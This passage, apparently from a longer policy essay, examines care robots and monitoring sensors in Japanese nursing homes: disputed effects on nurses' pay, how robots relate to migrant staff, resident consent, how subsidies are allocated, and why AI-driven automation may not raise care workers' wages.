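The size of the pay cut, 24% or about 81,000 yen a month, is also hard to explain. The researchers suggested that monitoring devices reduced night work, or that more nurses moved to part-time hours. If a night shift brings an allowance of 10,000 yen, a nurse would have to give up eight nights a month to lose that much. Special nursing homes usually have a nurse on call at night rather than on the premises, so few of their nurses worked that many night shifts. Shorter hours could account for more of the cut, but the survey didn't record hours, and managers chose which employees' pay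 to report.

The 2021 version also reported that robots lowered the share of revenue that homes spent on pay by 7.7 percentage points. If that share started at two-thirds and revenue held steady, a home would have cut its wage bill by about 12% while employing 26% more people, so the average employee would have earned about 30% less. Both estimates can be true only if a large part of the workforce moved to very short hours. Neither 2026 version reports the wage share.

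Care workers' pay barely changed in any version. The 2021 version attributed this to wages so close to the minimum that employers had hardly any room to cut them.

The evidence is too weak to show that robots cut nurses' pay. But anyone who cites the same study to show that robots create jobs should also take its estimated pay cut seriously, because both numbers come from the same calculation.

### Robots have not replaced migrant workers

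Japanese nursing homes have turned to both robots and migrant workers, although politicians and journalists often present robots as the alternative to immigration. Migrants have filled far more of the staffing gap. In the late 2025 survey, 65.1% of special nursing homes employed foreign staff, up from 44.9% in 2021. Yet 64.0% still said they were short of staff, so at least 29% had both foreign staff and a shortage. The share reporting a shortage had fallen by five points in a year, but the average shortfall in those homes had grown from 3.6 people to 5.5.

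The homes employed 3,862 foreign workers, or about six in each home that had any. The total shortfall was about 3,300 people, so it would have more than doubled without the foreign staff, unless the homes could have found other workers. By comparison, the government's time studies suggest that sensors and software save a home with 45 direct-care staff about one full-time worker. Only a quarter of the organisations the agency contacted replied, so the national figures could differ, but probably not by enough to reverse the comparison.

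James Wright argues in *Robots Won't Save Japan* that spending on care robots could make migration easier instead of making it unnecessary. He had described to Danely how care work is deskilled when looking after machines takes time away from residents. If that happened throughout a large, standardised home, workers would need less experience and less fluent Japanese, so employers could hire lower-paid migrants.

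Some of the survey answers fit this argument. Of the homes without foreign staff, 41.4% worried about workers' ability to communicate and keep records in Japanese. A machine that talks to residents, or software that writes the notes, would remove part of that obstacle. Changes in visa types suggest the opposite. Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, technical interns fell from 26.4% to 19.2% of foreign staff, while holders of the Specified Skilled Worker visa, who have passed tests in care and Japanese, rose from 29.8% to 42.5%. 溝川 takes this as a sign that homes prefer people with more expertise who can stay longer.

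Eggleston and colleagues tested whether robots lead homes to hire migrants. In 2017, 21% of homes with robots had hired foreign workers, compared with 14% of homes without them. But in the subsidy comparison, the estimated effect of robots was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the link doesn't appear to be causal.

That is weaker evidence against Wright than it sounds. The margin of error runs from 30 percentage points fewer homes hiring migrants to 22 points more, so the test could have missed a large effect in either direction. The data also predate the Specified Skilled Worker visa. And Wright's argument is mainly about what migrants do once they arrive, which the study didn't measure.

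A simpler explanation for the link is that the same homes can manage both. Larger homes have staff who can train newcomers and handle paperwork. In the late 2025 survey, 54.0% of homes with fewer than 50 places employed foreign staff, compared with 70.1% of those with 80 to 99. Homes without foreign staff mainly cited the cost of housing and qualifications (54.0%) and a lack of people or time for training (48.2%). Only 5.8% said residents wouldn't accept foreign staff.

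Migrant care workers could gain from robots that make the work less exhausting. Many of the foreign nurses who passed Japan's national exam between 2008 and 2019 later left the country, partly because of demanding conditions. Only 28.3% of the care homes with foreign staff expect those workers to stay long.

### Who agrees to the sensor?

Residents gain most clearly when a sensor replaces a restraint belt or a bed rail. ITIF, summarizing surveys by Lee and colleagues, reports reductions of 26% in bed sores and 7% in night-time falls, although the robots may not have caused these reductions.

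The effects on sleep and privacy are mostly predictions. The geriatric health facility that cut its night rounds from six to two spares each resident about 1,460 visits a year. A light sleeper would probably welcome that, but someone who wakes up frightened may want a person to open the door. Sensors can also spare residents unwanted human attention, since nobody has to check a nappy by hand if a device can tell that it is dry. But the device records something very private, and a camera can record much more than a mat that detects weight.

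Consent is difficult because many residents have dementia. A resident might agree to a sensor when she moves in, forget about it, and later be distressed to find a device above her bed. Under the payment rules, a home must get agreement from the resident or the family before it installs a monitor, and either can ask for it to be switched off. In practice, a son or daughter often decides. The resident is the one who loses privacy, but relatives may care more about preventing a fall, and the home may want the payment that goes with monitoring.

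A care home could reduce the problem by using the least intrusive device that works, asking residents again from time to time whether they consent, and treating repeated attempts to remove a sensor as a refusal. It also needs enough staff to care properly for people who say no, because otherwise residents can't really refuse.

The other worry is that residents will get less human contact. Technology frees little staff time for residents, although managers often say that it lets staff spend time with them. Monitoring devices save each night worker 17 minutes, which is 51 seconds per resident if she looks after 20 and spends all of it with them. Wright told Danely that workers at Sakura described good care as *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up", and that robots increased the distance between them and residents.

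Eggleston and colleagues cite a review in which nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect tasks but had stronger concerns about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people. Family carers in Hungary were similarly hesitant about using robots for feeding and personal care. People who need help on the toilet may feel differently, and some might prefer a machine to a stranger, particularly if it lets them manage alone.

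### Family carers

Relatives provide most eldercare in Japan, and few of them use robots. Danely spent years studying people who care for family members at home, some of them around the clock, and never saw a robot. The most advanced devices he found were emergency call buttons. The carers talked instead about touch and being physically close.

Family caregivers may benefit indirectly if technology helps a nursing home keep beds open. A better lifting device at home would help them more, since a daughter lifting her father there has no coworker to call for help.

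### Which providers get the money

Larger homes are more likely to adopt robots. In the simplest version of the analysis by Eggleston and colleagues, a home with twice as many residents was about seven percentage points more likely to have a robot in 2017, when 26% of homes had one. Good management mattered about as much. Homes with a human resources manager were seven points more likely to have a robot, and homes that tried to raise wages to keep staff were nine points more likely. Eggleston and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tosaka and colleagues, which found that adopters tended to be larger and to have younger staff and more of other kinds of equipment.

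The way Japan hands out subsidies favours the same homes. In 2017 prefectures typically gave them to nursing homes in the order they applied, and municipalities usually ignored a home's size, how dependent its residents were, and what equipment it already had. A home whose office manager watches for announcements will be near the front of the queue. Most providers without any technology have never applied for a subsidy.

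The monthly technology payment favours large homes even more, because the government pays it per resident while much of the paperwork is the same for every home. On the lower tier, a home with 90 residents receives about 108,000 yen a year, which pays for 45 hours of a care worker's time. A group home with 18 residents receives 21,600 yen, or nine hours. Home-help providers can't claim the payment.

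Everyone in Japan aged 40 or over pays into long-term care insurance, so people who will only ever use home help are helping to pay for sensors in large nursing homes. That may still be good value, because a sensor is more useful in a building with a night team than in a private house. But giving money to whoever applies first is a poor way to relieve the staff shortage where it is worst.

The nursing homes in the study are non-profit by law, so their subsidies don't enrich shareholders. Robot makers gain from both development grants and sales to subsidised customers.

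### Why scarce physical work might pay more

If AI automates office work years before robots can do physical work, many economists would expect pay for physical work to rise because it would become a bottleneck. However cheap everything else became, people couldn't have more of what they want without more physical work.

Suppose 100 workers provide all of a town's services, and each service takes one hour of office work and one hour of physical work. With 50 people in each kind of job, the town gets 50 services an hour. AI then makes office workers ten times as productive. If everyone stayed in the same job, the town would still get only 50 services an hour, because the physical workers couldn't do any more. Employers would compete for physical workers, and office workers would move to physical jobs. With 9 people in the office and 91 in physical jobs, the town would get 90 services an hour.

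That is 80% more per worker. If workers receive everything they produce, average pay also rises by 80%, even for physical workers who do the same work as before. If the owners of the AI take a third of the 90 services, pay rises by only 20%.

The result depends on people wanting more services as they get richer. If the town were content with 50, it would need 5 office workers and 50 physical workers. The other 45 would compete for physical jobs, and pay would fall.

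In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model jobs in which every task affects the value of the others. When machines take over some of the tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, and their income can rise. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo models a more distant future in which computers can do all the work that growth depends on. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. So physical workers could gain while the automation of physical work lags, and lose that advantage when the lag ends.

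A related theory by Acemoglu and Restrepo predicts that wages won't fall in ageing countries that develop their own robots in response to a shortage of workers, as Japan has. The 2021 finding on nurses' pay goes against this prediction, which is one more reason to want better data.

### Why pay in care may not follow

In the town, physical workers earn more because customers pay more for services. A Japanese nursing home can't raise its prices, so it can't easily compete for workers by raising wages. The government planned to raise care fees by 2.03% in 2026, with 1.95 percentage points going to staff pay. According to 溝川, that is enough for raises of up to 19,000 yen a month, or about 5% of average pay.

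If pay makes up two-thirds of a care home's costs, matching a 20% raise in other physical jobs would mean raising fees by about 13%, nearly seven times the amount set aside for pay in 2026. A country made richer by AI could afford this, but the government would have to collect the money through premiums or taxes. Care workers would therefore have to wait for the government to budget for a raise, while builders could get one as soon as customers offered more.

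Something like this is already happening. In October 2025, care had 4.07 job openings per applicant, compared with 1.10 across all occupations. Of the short-staffed homes in the late 2025 survey, 77.9% blamed pay that was lower than in other industries, up from 65.7% a year earlier, when pay elsewhere was rising quickly. Of all the homes surveyed, 90.6% were raising some salaries because the minimum wage had gone up.

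Staff and families bear much of the burden of the shortage. Of the short-staffed homes, 52.7% were covering gaps with extra overtime, and 8.4% were considering cutting back or closing services, the highest share since the agency began asking. When a home closes beds, relatives do the work without pay, so the shortage burdens families more than it burdens the government.

Most care workers are women, and this may also hold pay down. Employers and governments have long paid little for work that women do at home for nothing. Workers who need hours that fit around their families can't easily leave for building or warehouse jobs where pay is rising, so a nursing home can keep them without matching those wages.

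AI could relieve the shortage of care workers while leaving their pay low. Women hold many of the clerical jobs that AI can do, and some who lose those jobs may turn to care work. Residents would benefit from the extra staff, but the government would have less reason to raise fees.

The shortage could still force the government to act, and the 2026 increase is a small example. Care workers have a long time to benefit, because even if a robot that lifts residents on its own went on sale in 2032, it might not reach half of Japanese homes until around 2046. A care worker who is 45 today would be 65 by then, so her pay depends far more on the fees the government sets than on robots.
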